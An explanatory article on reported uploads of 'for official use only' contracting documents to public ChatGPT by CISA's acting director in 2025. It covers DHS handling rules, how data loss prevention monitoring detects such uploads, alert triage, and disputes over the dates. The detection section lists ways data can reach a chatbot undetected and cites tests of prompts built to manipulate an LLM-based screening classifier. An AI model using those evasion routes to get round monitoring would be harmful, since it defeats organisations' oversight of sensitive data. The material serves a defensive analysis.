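# The security alerts and DHS review that followed the acting CISA director's ChatGPT uploads

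## What happened at CISA in the summer of 2025, and how is it known?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure. In the summer of 2025, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to four unnamed DHS officials cited by Politico. The documents were not classified, but they were marked "for official use only" (FOUO), a label DHS puts on sensitive material not meant for the public. Automated monitoring flagged the uploads, and senior DHS officials opened an internal review of whether the uploads had damaged government security.

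That review's conclusions are not publicly known. Politico first reported the story on 27 January 2026. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), a summary published the next day, reported that it was unclear what conclusions, if any, the reviewers had reached. No outlet has since reported an answer from an official.

### The agency and its acting director

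Gottumukkala came to CISA in May 2025 from South Dakota, where he had been the state's chief information officer. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security and a former governor of South Dakota, picked him as CISA's deputy director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he would manage day-to-day operations and that his background was in software engineering, not cybersecurity or homeland security. When CISA announced the appointment, it cited his more than 24 years in information technology and his doctorate in information systems.

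Bridget Bean was still running the agency when that announcement went out. Gottumukkala became acting director the same month and remained deputy director; CISA's official profile, *Dr. Madhu Gottumukkala*, lists both titles. President Trump had nominated Sean Plankey as permanent director, but a senator blocked the nomination, so Gottumukkala stayed in charge. He was the highest-ranking political appointee at CISA, and he asked one of the agency's own offices for access to ChatGPT.

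### What "for official use only" means

DHS's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), a management directive that the department later reissued, defines FOUO as "unclassified information of a sensitive nature" whose unauthorised disclosure could harm a person's privacy or welfare, the conduct of federal programmes, or other operations essential to the national interest. The term excludes information that qualifies as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

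FOUO marking differs from classification partly in who can apply it. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can make the initial decision to classify information. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Annual Report to the President of the United States*, from the National Archives body that oversees the system, lists 1,661 such delegations across 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024. Any DHS employee or contractor can mark a document FOUO if its contents fall into one of eleven listed categories, and a supervisor can mark other material originating in his or her area. The categories are broad, covering system security plans and information that could put staff in physical danger, but also information that someone could sell for profit and anything that might be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

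A person doesn't need a security clearance to read an FOUO document, only a "need-to-know", meaning that their official duties require it. Staff may keep such documents in a locked drawer and may send them by ordinary email where encryption is impractical. They may not send them to personal email accounts, post them on public websites or pass them electronically to unauthorised people. DHS wrote these rules long before chatbots existed, but the ban on passing documents electronically to unauthorised people is the obvious one to apply to a file sent to an outside company.

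The FOUO marking alone is weak evidence of how sensitive the uploaded files were. It shows that someone at DHS thought the contents needed protection, but not why. DHS must review each FOUO document individually when a member of the public requests it, and may find that it can be released.

The government has been trying to retire the FOUO marking for well over a decade. Federal News Network reported that agencies had built up more than 100 different labels for sensitive unclassified material. In 2010 President Obama signed an executive order to replace them with one system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI has common categories and handling rules, whereas FOUO was one department's own arrangement. The implementing rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Marking* (2017), permits only CUI markings on such material and requires agencies to drop the older ones on a timetable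 set for each agency.

The Defense Department no longer treats FOUO as a valid marking, and an old FOUO document there does not automatically count as CUI, according to the DoD CUI Program's *For Official Use Only (FOUO)*. DHS moved more slowly. At the end of fiscal 2024, it told the Information Security Oversight Office that its CUI policy and physical safeguards were complete, but listed the date for its information system safeguards as "TBD". The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, began marking new documents as CUI only in July 2026. In *Coast Guard adopts 'CUI' framework to better protect sensitive information*, Barido (2026) told Coast Guard personnel to keep protecting CUI exactly as they had protected FOUO material. It was therefore not unusual for CISA documents to carry the older FOUO label in 2025, and the label's age is no reason to think that the handling rules had lapsed.

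### Public ChatGPT and DHSChat

Whether an FOUO document is suitable for a chatbot depends mostly on where the document goes. When a user attaches a file in the public version of ChatGPT, the file goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model processes it. OpenAI then holds the material under its consumer terms and may use it to improve answers for other users, as TechRepublic noted. The upload discloses the file to one company and does not publish it, but the government no longer controls the file.

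DHS had built its own alternative to ChatGPT. In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024) announced DHSChat in December 2024, an internal chatbot open at first to about 19,000 headquarters employees and to pilot users in ten of the department's operating agencies. DHS configured it so that what staff type or upload stays inside federal networks.

The limits on DHSChat seem to have loosened in its first months. At the launch, Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024) reported that the department meant to keep it away from sensitive personal information, such as Social Security numbers and medical records, and that staff could not use it for classified information. By June 2025 the Coast Guard was telling members they could use DHSChat for FOUO documents, CUI without special designations and personally identifiable information, and could upload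 up to 20 documents, according to Murray's *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (2025). The same notice told members to stop using commercial tools like ChatGPT for work because of a new DHS policy.

That notice is dated 25 June 2025, about a month after Gottumukkala became acting director. So at least one part of DHS had an approved tool that accepted documents with this marking in the summer of the uploads. Murray was writing for the Coast Guard, so her notice is only indirect evidence of what CISA staff could do with DHSChat at the time.

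### The events in order

When Gottumukkala arrived, DHS was blocking ChatGPT for most of its employees for fear that sensitive information could be retained or reused outside federal systems. Soon after arriving, he asked CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, which runs the agency's own technology, for special permission to use it. The American Bazaar's *Indian American acting cyber chief accused of leaking sensitive files* (2026) attributes this to three of Politico's four officials.

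Gottumukkala received what CISA calls an exception, which lets a particular user reach a service that the network blocks by default. The claim that the office gave it unwillingly rests on one official, who told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, described an ordinary authorisation. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* quotes her most fully: "an authorised temporary exception granted to some employees". Both descriptions could be true, since the head of an agency can press a subordinate office for something that other staff also have. Neither TechRepublic nor The American Bazaar names the person who approved the request or gives Gottumukkala's reasons for making it.

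An exception of this kind allows a user to open ChatGPT but does not settle whether he may put FOUO material into it. McCarthy said that the acting director had permission to use the tool "with DHS controls in place", but she did not describe the controls or say whether he could enter such material.

The uploads followed during the summer. Cybersecurity sensors detected them and generated several alerts. An alert is an automatic record that activity has matched a monitoring rule, and a person must still assess it. The officials say the alerts came in August, while CISA says he last used ChatGPT in mid-July.

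Senior DHS officials then began the review, which some accounts call a damage assessment. Gottumukkala met with them to go over what he had uploaded, and the department's acting general counsel and chief information officer helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala also met with CISA's chief information officer, identified only as Costello in TechRepublic's account, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material.

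None of this was public for more than five months. Senator Grassley (2026), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, dates the first report to 27 January 2026 and credits it to the Politico journalist John Sakellariadis. About a month after the report appeared, DHS moved Gottumukkala out of CISA and made him the department's director of strategic implementation. New India Abroad's *Madhu Gottumukkala reassigned from CISA to DHS director* lists a security-related incident, contract cancellations and internal disputes among the troubles that preceded the move. This order of events does not show what the DHS review found.

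### Where the account comes from

Nearly all of this comes from Sakellariadis's article. TechRepublic, The American Bazaar and the other outlets that covered the story in the following days mostly repeated it, so their coverage adds little evidence. Grassley also relied on the article, and his first question to Gottumukkala was whether its allegations were accurate.

Politico's four officials did not all vouch for everything. The retellings preserve enough of the attribution to show how many stood behind each claim:

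| Claim | Officials cited |
|---|---|
| Gottumukkala uploaded the files, and alerts and an internal review followed | Four |
| The files were unclassified but included contracting documents marked FOUO | Four |
| He asked for special permission soon after arriving in May | Three |
| He met with senior DHS officials to go over what he had uploaded | Two |
| Several alerts came in the first week of August alone | One |
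| He "forced CISA's hand" to get access, then abused it | One |

The claim that the review took place at the DHS level is hard to place in the table because the accounts cite different numbers of officials for it. TechRepublic cites all four officials near the top of its article but only two further down. The American Bazaar cites four. The lower figure is safer to rely on, though nothing in the accounts suggests that the other two officials disagreed.

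Four officials agreeing on the core of the story is decent evidence for it, but weaker than four independent observations would be. People in one department may have heard about an incident from each other, and the retellings describe the sources only as familiar with the matter. Readers also can't check the officials' motives, and CISA was divided by the time they spoke. TechRepublic recounts an earlier Politico story in which at least six career staff were put on leave after a polygraph test that, according to DHS, Gottumukkala had requested and failed. He told Congress that he did not accept the premise of that description. TechRepublic also reports that he tried to remove Costello as chief information officer and that other political appointees stopped him. These conflicts give no reason to think the officials invented anything, but they are a reason to put more weight on what all four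 said happened than on one official's view of how Gottumukkala behaved.

The other direct source is McCarthy's emailed statement. She sent it to several outlets, including MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, which reported it in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. McCarthy was speaking for the agency that Gottumukkala led, so she had good reason to present his conduct favorably. Her concessions that he used ChatGPT, and that he did so under an exception to a default block, are therefore the firmest facts in the case. She called the use "short-term and limited".

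In the sentences that these outlets quote, McCarthy disputes when he last used the tool. She neither confirms nor denies that he uploaded FOUO documents, and she does not mention the alerts or the review. Press officers often leave out what they would rather not discuss or are not free to discuss, so her silence is poor evidence either way. The public record of the uploads still rests on the four officials.

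## How do automated systems detect a sensitive upload to a chatbot?

Organizations usually catch sensitive uploads with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing data for sensitive content and then blocks it, warns the user or raises an alert. It can run on an employee's laptop, on the gateway that connects an office to the internet, or both. Neither CISA nor any of the four officials has publicly named the product that flagged Gottumukkala's uploads or described its rules. But how such products generally work is well documented, which narrows down what the reported alerts could mean.

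Suppose a federal employee tries to upload a contracting document from an agency laptop to public ChatGPT, and the document has "for official use only" at the foot of each page.

### The default block and the exception

The browser's request goes to a web gateway, a server between the agency's computers and outside sites. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of controls for federal agencies, describes gateways that log connections and block particular addresses and domain names. If the agency blocks ChatGPT's domain, the employee sees an error page and the file stays on the laptop.

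Under another control in the catalogue, SC-7(5), agencies refuse all traffic they have not specifically approved. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* gives an older wording that allows only "essential and approved" connections in either direction. CISA's default block on ChatGPT, with exceptions for particular users, follows the same principle.

The gateway has to identify users before it can let one person through and block everyone else. CISA's *TIC 3.0 Security Capabilities Catalog* (2023) lists authenticated proxies, which make users log in before they can reach outside sites, so that the rules can differ by user, group or location. The catalogue is part of Trusted Internet Connections (TIC), a federal programme that began in 2007 by consolidating agencies' networks and standardising security at their edges, according to CISA's *TIC 3.0 Program Guidebook* (2025).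 With an authenticated proxy, an exception is a single policy entry that lets a named user reach a named site, perhaps until a set date.

When administrators exempt a user from the block, the gateway still examines what he sends unless they also exempt him from DLP. Uploads from users exempt from the block most need examining, because the block already stops everyone else's.

### Reading encrypted traffic

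Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the connection between a browser and ChatGPT. A gateway that only passes the connection along can record where the data went and how much was sent, but it cannot read an uploaded file.

To read the document, the gateway has to "break and inspect" the connection. In CISA's definition, such a system ends the encrypted connection, logs the readable text or applies policy to it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The employee's laptop trusts a certificate the agency installed, so the browser accepts the gateway in ChatGPT's place. The laptop then has an encrypted connection to the gateway, which has a separate one to OpenAI, and the document is readable at the gateway.

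Netskope's *CISA’s SASE Guidance Changes the TIC Compliance Calculus* (2026) explains that without this step, an agency knows that someone sent a prompt but not whether it contained personal information. Netskope sells inspection products and was arguing for more inspection in response to guidance CISA issued in June 2026, but it is right on this point. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* reported that CISA no longer recommends breaking and inspecting TLS traffic in every case, because the practice is complex and slows connections. CISA suggested looking for suspicious patterns in traffic that stays encrypted. Pattern analysis might detect an unusually large upload to ChatGPT, but it could not detect a marking in a document's footer. The guidance came nearly a year after Gottumukkala's uploads, so it is weak evidence of how CISA inspected traffic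 in 2025.

Software on the laptop can examine the file before the browser encrypts it. NIST says agencies may place defences against exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system, at internal endpoints as well as at the network's outer boundary.

Neither arrangement covers every route to a chatbot. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) lists personal devices, copying and pasting in the browser, and encrypted tunnels as ways for data to reach one undetected. Pasted text passes through a gateway that decrypts traffic, but a tool that monitors only file transfers will miss it. The agency's sensors cannot detect an upload if an employee photographs the screen with a personal phone and sends the picture over a mobile network.

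### Matching the content

Once the software has the document's text, it compares the text with its rules. It can do this in several ways, which fail on different documents.

The simplest detection rule searches for a fixed phrase. "For official use only" suits this method because it is a standard phrase that people add to identify a document, and it rarely appears in ordinary writing. A rule that also covers capitals and the abbreviation FOUO should catch nearly every intact file that carries the marking. Other rules match text with a regular format, such as Social Security numbers. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) note in *PolicyGuard* that such tools detect structured identifiers well but cannot tell a working password key from a sample key in a manual.

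The keyword rule works only if the text it scans includes the marking. If the employee pastes three paragraphs of the contracting document into the chat without the footer, the rule misses them, though they are just as sensitive. It also misses an early draft that nobody has marked yet, and a scanned page if the software doesn't convert images to text. Some of the best-known leaks to chatbots involved this kind of material. Source code, for example, doesn't usually have a confidentiality notice on every page, and *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse* reports that Samsung banned generative AI services after employees pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT in March 2023.

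Keyword rules also flag harmless files. The IRS's *Symantec Data Loss Prevention*, a publicly available privacy assessment of the agency's DLP system, has "For Official Use Only" where the names of the responsible staff would go. A keyword rule for that phrase would raise an alert about anyone who uploaded the document to a chatbot.

**Document fingerprints.** Administrators register sensitive documents in advance. The software divides each one into short overlapping runs of words, converts every run into a number, and stores the numbers as the document's fingerprint. It then converts outgoing text the same way and counts the matches. Because the comparison doesn't rely on the footer, it can catch the three pasted paragraphs. It will miss text that someone has thoroughly reworded and any document that nobody registered, including most of what staff wrote that week. Contracting documents share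 long standard clauses, so the fingerprint of a sensitive contract can match a published one unless administrators exclude the common text.

*SafeGPT* (2026) describes a method similar to fingerprinting but with looser matching. The system first runs a fast pattern search, then uses a model to recognise sensitive names from their context, and finally compares the prompt's meaning with the organisation's internal documents. This last step could catch a paraphrase, but only if the organisation has a relevant document to compare it with.

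**Trained classifiers** are models that predict from the text itself whether it is sensitive. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway for AI services. The company added a classifier to its pattern rules because whether a date or a number needs protecting often depends on the words around it. It runs both kinds of detection inside its own network, before anything goes to an outside provider. According to the paper, accuracy varies with the type of data, and the system lowers exposure without guaranteeing that nothing sensitive gets out.

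Park and colleagues tested a language model as a classifier, using a 106-line policy in plain English to screen prompts before they reached a coding assistant. Of the 927 test prompts, 368 should have been stopped; these included attempts to manipulate the classifier as well as credentials and confidential information. The model blocked or held 355 of the 368 (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless prompts (3.0%).

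Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. The same model caught only 60.1% when a one-line instruction replaced the policy. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 64.1% with the full policy and had a false alarm rate of 14.7%. Park and colleagues generated their test prompts from templates about coding work, so their results are only indirect evidence about contracting documents. They also found it worth adding two lines telling the model to treat Korean confidentiality markings as grounds for blocking, so markings can help a classifier even though it can work without them.

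### Block, warn or only alert

When the software finds a match, it blocks the upload, warns the employee but lets them continue, or allows the upload and quietly raises an alert, depending on what the administrators have chosen. The payments company's gateway can also remove the sensitive passages, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the chatbot's reply.

Park and colleagues, like the payments company, chose to block a prompt whenever a check fails to finish. They reason that a missed secret is an irreversible exposure, while a false alarm only inconveniences someone. That seems right for passwords, but less clearly so for ordinary office documents, because an employee who is blocked repeatedly may switch to a personal phone.

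Federal guidance leaves room for tools that block an upload and tools that only record it. NIST's control SC-7(10), titled "Prevent Exfiltration", covers both intentional and unintentional cases. It calls for agencies to test their defences at intervals they set, and mentions DLP as one technique among many. CISA's catalogue defines DLP as technologies that "detect instances of the exfiltration, either malicious or accidental, of agency data". A tool that only recorded an upload as it left would fit that definition.

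An alert doesn't show whether the file left the network, because software can send one whether it is set to block uploads or only to report them. It also doesn't show intent, since the same rule matches careless and deliberate uploads.

### False alarms and triage

An analyst then has to decide whether the alert matters. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if sensitive uploads are rare.

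In a hypothetical example, staff at an agency upload 10,000 files to chatbots, and 10 of the files are sensitive. The detector catches 95% of sensitive files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts (95% of 10) and 99.9 false ones (1% of 9,990), so fewer than one in eleven of its roughly 109 alerts are real.

The result depends mostly on how common sensitive files are. This table keeps the same invented detector and changes only their share of the 10,000 uploads:

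| Sensitive files | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 3,480 (34.8%) | 3,306 | 65 | 98% |

The last row uses a real figure. According to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, the security vendor Cyberhaven monitored 7 million workers and classed 34.8% of the data they submitted to AI tools as sensitive. This is a share of data rather than files, and it depends on what Cyberhaven's software counts as sensitive. An agency that defined sensitive data this broadly would get few false alerts but thousands of true ones, many of them presumably trivial, and its analysts would still have to choose which to review.

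Test scores can make a detector look better than it will be in use. In Park and colleagues' test, the classifier should have stopped about 40% of the prompts, and because that share was so high, 95% of the prompts it did stop were correct catches. In the invented agency, where one file in a thousand is sensitive, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 309 alerts, and only 3% of them would be for sensitive files.

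A single alert therefore justifies a check but doesn't establish that a file is sensitive. If each of the 109 alerts takes ten minutes to check, an analyst spends about 18 hours finding nine or ten sensitive files. A detector that caught every sensitive file would barely help, because it would still raise 110 alerts, 100 of them false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 20 alerts, half of them real.

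Analysts can also use what they know about the user. An alert about someone who handles contracts every day deserves more attention than the agency's average alert, because sensitive files make up a larger share of that person's uploads. The analyst would normally read the matched passage and check whether the document is already public, whether the user had permission to send it, and whether the software blocked it. Some of this is harder when the user runs the agency, since an analyst on its staff would be judging the head of their own chain of command. Published accounts don't say whether CISA or DHS staff handled the first alerts about Gottumukkala.

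One user can easily set off a dozen alerts. Each file can produce its own, and a document with an FOUO footer and a Social Security number matches two rules. If the laptop and the gateway both inspect the document, each may report both matches, making four alerts. In a hypothetical case, three such files would produce twelve. Trying again after a block adds more, as does pasting parts of the document into follow-up questions. These alerts are not independent evidence, because a rule that is wrong about a standard footer will be wrong about every file with that footer.

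False alerts can also harm the people they concern. FedScoop reported on a DHS privacy assessment of continuous-monitoring tools for federal networks, which relied on login banners and user agreements to tell staff about the monitoring. The assessment found no procedure for employees to see the data about them on agency dashboards or correct mistakes in it. DHS has also widened the range of conduct it watches for. Route Fifty's *DHS expands insider threat program* (2020) reported that the department's programme on threats from its own staff had grown to include activities unrelated to leaks of classified information, by people with or without security clearances. A programme that broad could cover an upload of unclassified FOUO documents. IBTimes UK reproduces a social media post by International Cyber Digest, from the day after Politico's report, which says that Gottumukkala "triggered insider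 threat alerts". TechRepublic's fuller account of the officials' claims doesn't mention the insider threat programme, so the post is weak evidence that the programme was involved.

### What the alerts at CISA show

TechRepublic attributes the detection to "cybersecurity sensors" and describes the warnings as designed to prevent the loss or mishandling of government data, which sounds like data loss prevention (DLP) software. The other well-known sensors on federal networks, which belong to CISA's intrusion detection system, match that description poorly. CISA's *NCPS* (2019), a privacy assessment of that system, says that it alerts analysts to malicious activity and to specific cyber threats defined in advance, and a contracting document being uploaded to ChatGPT is neither. The alerts could also have come from a cruder rule that flags any file sent to a chatbot, regardless of content.

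CISA's guidance doesn't show which tools the agency was using. The Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) catalogue lists data loss prevention (DLP) for files, email and web traffic, but says these network-level capabilities may or may not apply in a given case. CISA's *Trusted Internet Connections* explains that agencies with an alternative no longer have to send their traffic through the programme's central access points, and can fit their defences to their own tolerance for risk. *Updated TIC 3.0 Security Capabilities Catalog (SCC) to v3.2*, which announces a later edition of the catalogue, likewise leaves agencies to decide how strict each measure needs to be. The IRS assessment shows that at least one federal agency uses DLP to protect controlled unclassified information, but CISA may have bought a different product and set it up differently.

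A keyword rule would catch documents marked FOUO and miss unmarked ones. If such a rule flagged the uploads, it is unsurprising that the reported documents carried the marking, and the rule may have missed other sensitive files. Gottumukkala may have uploaded nothing else sensitive, but the lack of other alerts would not be good evidence of that.

The number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of files. One official described several alerts in a single week, which could mean several documents or one document that matched several rules. Senior officials later met with Gottumukkala about the material and opened a review. They probably would not have done so over a stray footer, so their response is better evidence than the number of alerts that these were not false alarms.

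McCarthy said the acting director had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", a statement Hansen also reported for MeriTalk. The controls may have been technical, such as a gateway that kept inspecting his traffic after the exception let him through. They may have been account settings, such as one that stopped OpenAI from training on his chats. Or they may have been administrative, such as an end date, a list of permitted uses or a briefing on what not to upload. The exception was temporary, so there was probably at least a time limit, and the reported alerts suggest that some monitoring was working too. The statement doesn't show that the controls kept his inputs inside federal networks, as DHSChat's configuration does.

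The phrase also does not show that the controls blocked anything. A rule to block files with a literal FOUO marking would have been easy to write. Either no such rule applied to his traffic, or one did and at least some of the alerts recorded failed uploads.

The later review makes it more likely that at least some files got through. The officials say that the department's acting general counsel and chief information officer helped to assess the harm, and there would have been little to assess if reviewers had known from the logs that the software stopped every upload. This inference isn't certain, because TechRepublic reports that the review also looked at whether the uploads broke departmental policy, and a blocked attempt could do that. Reviewers might also have started work before they knew whether any files had got through.

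Senator Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala for a list of the documents he had uploaded and any guidance he had received on the scope of his use. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. That question implies that OpenAI had received them, but Grassley relied on Politico's report and offered no separate evidence. Logs from the data loss prevention (DLP) software would be more useful because they commonly show whether the software blocked or allowed an upload, but neither CISA nor DHS has published any.

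## Which details of the uploads and alerts are disputed?

The main dispute is over dates. Officials told Politico that the alerts came in August 2025, and one said there were several in the first week of the month. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, replied that Gottumukkala "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorized temporary exception" (quoted in Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*). If both accounts are right, the alerts in the first week of August came two to three weeks after he last used ChatGPT.

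The dates matter because he may no longer have had permission to use ChatGPT if he uploaded the files in August. If he uploaded them in July under the exception, the only question is whether he should have put FOUO material into it.

Later accounts resolve the conflict over dates in incompatible ways, and none offers new evidence. Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* states as fact that the uploads occurred in early August, then gives CISA's mid-July date without comment. Da Costa's *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT* places the uploads in July and the warnings in August. Freestone (2026), in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, has the uploads running "between mid-July and early August", treating the two rival dates as the start and end of one period. Pandagle (2026), in *CISA Acting Director’s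 ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims*, treats mid-July as the date of the authorisation. Hansen reported only that CISA's dates differ from Politico's, and the public evidence establishes no more than that.

### Four ways to read the dates

**Late alerts about July uploads.** Gottumukkala may have stopped using ChatGPT in mid-July, and the monitoring may not have flagged his uploads until August. A purely technical delay that long would be surprising. The White House budget office memorandum *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), still in force that summer, directed agencies to forward required log data to central monitoring systems automatically and in "near real-time". Agencies had a year to comply with this requirement, and CISA was responsible for advising them on it.

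But the memorandum sets how fast log data must reach the monitoring system, not how fast anyone must check it for FOUO documents. An analyst could have run a new detection rule over stored traffic in August. After the temporary exceptions ended, CISA could have reviewed how people had used them. The official who described the first week of August may also have dated the alerts by when they reached senior staff.

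**Continued use.** He may have kept using ChatGPT into August. This is the simplest explanation of the alerts, since DLP software usually raises an alert as the file is uploaded. McCarthy's date would then be wrong, at least on the ordinary meaning of her words. She might have been given the exception's planned end date and mistaken it for the date of his last session. That error is less likely because CISA could have checked the date in its own logs, and DHS officials who had seen the review could have contradicted a false one.

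McCarthy's sentence could mean that mid-July was the last time he used ChatGPT *with permission*, without ruling out later use. That reading seems strained, because she offered the date to dispute Politico's reporting, and it does so only if it covers all his use. CISA also blocks ChatGPT by default, so the block should have stopped him from opening the site once his exception ended, unless someone forgot to remove the exception. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reports that another CISA statement, issued on 28 January, again described use under a temporary exception, which fits either reading.

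The officials may have misdated the events. They were speaking more than five months later, and only one of them is cited for the first week of August. There is better support for August as the month. Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT* cites all four officials for the claim that Gottumukkala met that month with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel about the handling of FOUO material. Rude Vulture is not a strong source, for reasons given below, but Cyber Security News and Pandagle also date those meetings to August. If they are right, the response was under way by the end of August, though the first alerts could still have come in July.

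The most likely of the four explanations is probably that the uploads happened in July and the alerts came late, because that requires only an ordinary delay, without anyone having been wrong. It is only slightly more likely than the others, and nobody at CISA or DHS has publicly offered it.

### The records that would decide between them

Three times would settle most of this: when the files left, when the software raised the alerts, and when the exception ended.

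| What happened | Uploads | Alerts | End of the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| July uploads, flagged late | By mid-July | August | Any date after the uploads |
| Use continued, and CISA's date is wrong | August | August | August or later |
| Only the authorised use ended in mid-July | August | August | Mid-July |
| The officials' date is wrong | By mid-July | July | Any date after the uploads |

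The gateway logs should show the upload times. Young required agencies to record an accurate timestamp, the destination address and, where appropriate, the username for each event, and to protect the logs against tampering. Agencies that did not decrypt their traffic had to log only the metadata available to them, which would show when a ChatGPT session took place but not which document was uploaded.

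The alert records matter most for the explanation that the uploads were flagged late, because they commonly hold both the time of the upload and the time the rule fired. The paperwork for the exception should give its start and end dates, and the gateway's configuration history would show whether anyone removed his access on time. The history of the ChatGPT account he used would include sessions from devices outside CISA's network, though a user can delete conversations from it.

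CISA may no longer have the gateway logs. *M-21-31 compliance*, a guide to a government cloud service's logging under the 2021 memorandum, lists that service's retention as 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. On that schedule, logs from July and August 2025 would last until early 2028. But the budget office rescinded the memorandum, including its retention requirement, in May 2026. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) attributes the decision to demands that had proved impractical for most agencies, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use.

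Agencies now have to keep logs retrievable for one year, which for these logs ended in the summer of 2026. Vought noted that federal records schedules may require agencies to keep logs longer. The DHS reviewers would also have had good reason to copy the relevant entries into their own file, so the evidence may survive even if the original logs are gone.

### Who else could use ChatGPT

Accounts also disagree about how unusual Gottumukkala's access was. According to Mediaite, DHS was blocking ChatGPT for "all" its employees when he arrived. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* says he received an exception while DHS prohibited other employees from using the tool. Rude Vulture, citing three officials, reported that he obtained clearance other employees lacked. TechRepublic and Hansen wrote that the block applied to "most" employees, and McCarthy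 said "some employees" had the exception.

Loose wording may explain most of this disagreement. A default block covers everyone until someone grants an exception, so "all" could be accurate for the day the acting director arrived in May and "some employees" for July. The accounts may also refer to different groups, since the reporters described a department-wide block and McCarthy described exceptions at one agency within the department.

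McCarthy's statement makes it hard to maintain that nobody else had access, because CISA could easily check the number of exceptions. But her statement doesn't show that Gottumukkala's access was ordinary, because she did not say how many employees had exceptions, when they got them or what for. If a handful of engineers had permission to test chatbots, her statement would be true and the acting director's access would still have been unusual. A dated list of exceptions, with the reason for each, would resolve this.

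At least one organisation has misdescribed the terms of his exception. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, said in *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* that Gottumukkala was "authorized to upload" FOUO contracting materials. Neither CISA nor the officials are reported to have said that. CISA says he had permission to use ChatGPT, and one official complained that he abused that access.

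Earlier DHS policy suggests what an exception might have allowed. Boyce wrote in December 2024 that the department had begun letting staff use commercial tools such as ChatGPT in 2023, "on publicly available information only". That was before the stricter 2025 policy that Murray reported. If Gottumukkala's exception restored the earlier terms, it would not have covered internal contracting documents marked FOUO. But CISA has not published the exception's terms, and officials could have written broader ones for the head of the agency.

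### "At least four" documents and a "routine audit"

Pandagle's article, published two days after Politico's report, puts the number of uploaded documents at "at least four", as do Rude Vulture's undated article and Freestone's article from September 2026.

Freestone is the only one of the three who links the claim to a document, Grassley's letter of 5 February 2026 to Gottumukkala, but the letter does not support it. Grassley refers to "sensitive contracting documents" without giving a number, and asks for a copy and list of everything uploaded, which suggests that he did not know how many there were. He doesn't mention July or August, so the letter doesn't support Freestone's dates either. Grassley also did not treat the matter as established. Writing to CISA about a different leak in June, Grassley (2026) still referred to "allegations" that its previous acting director "may have exposed"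 sensitive information.

The figure could have come from Politico's reporting, but neither Pandagle nor Rude Vulture gives a source for it. TechRepublic, Mediaite, Cyber Security News and Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Cyber Defense Agency Head Posted Sensitive Information Online* all follow that reporting closely, and none gives a count, which would be odd if Politico had reported one. Somebody may have confused the number of documents with the number of officials. The figure isn't implausible, since the accounts consistently refer to documents in the plural, but the number of documents is best treated as unknown for now.

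Accounts also differ on whether an audit found the uploads. Pandagle wrote that an "internal audit" flagged them. Rude Vulture wrote that a "routine audit" of the prompts sent to ChatGPT revealed the violations, and that automated systems also generated alerts in the first week of August. Neither names a source for the audit. Grassley does not mention an audit, and TechRepublic and Daily Caller News Foundation credit automated monitoring alone. Pandagle and Rude Vulture also both give the count, which suggests that they share a source, so they shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation.

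There could have been both an audit and automated alerts. Software could have flagged the uploads and staff could then have gone through the stored prompts, or a scheduled audit could have consisted of running detection rules over a month's traffic. An audit would also help reconcile the dates, since uploads made in July could ordinarily come to light in an August audit. But the audit claim is unsourced, so it would be a mistake to use it to settle a conflict between two sourced details. If the audit did happen, CISA must have been keeping the text of his prompts, which would be some evidence about the "DHS controls" McCarthy mentioned.

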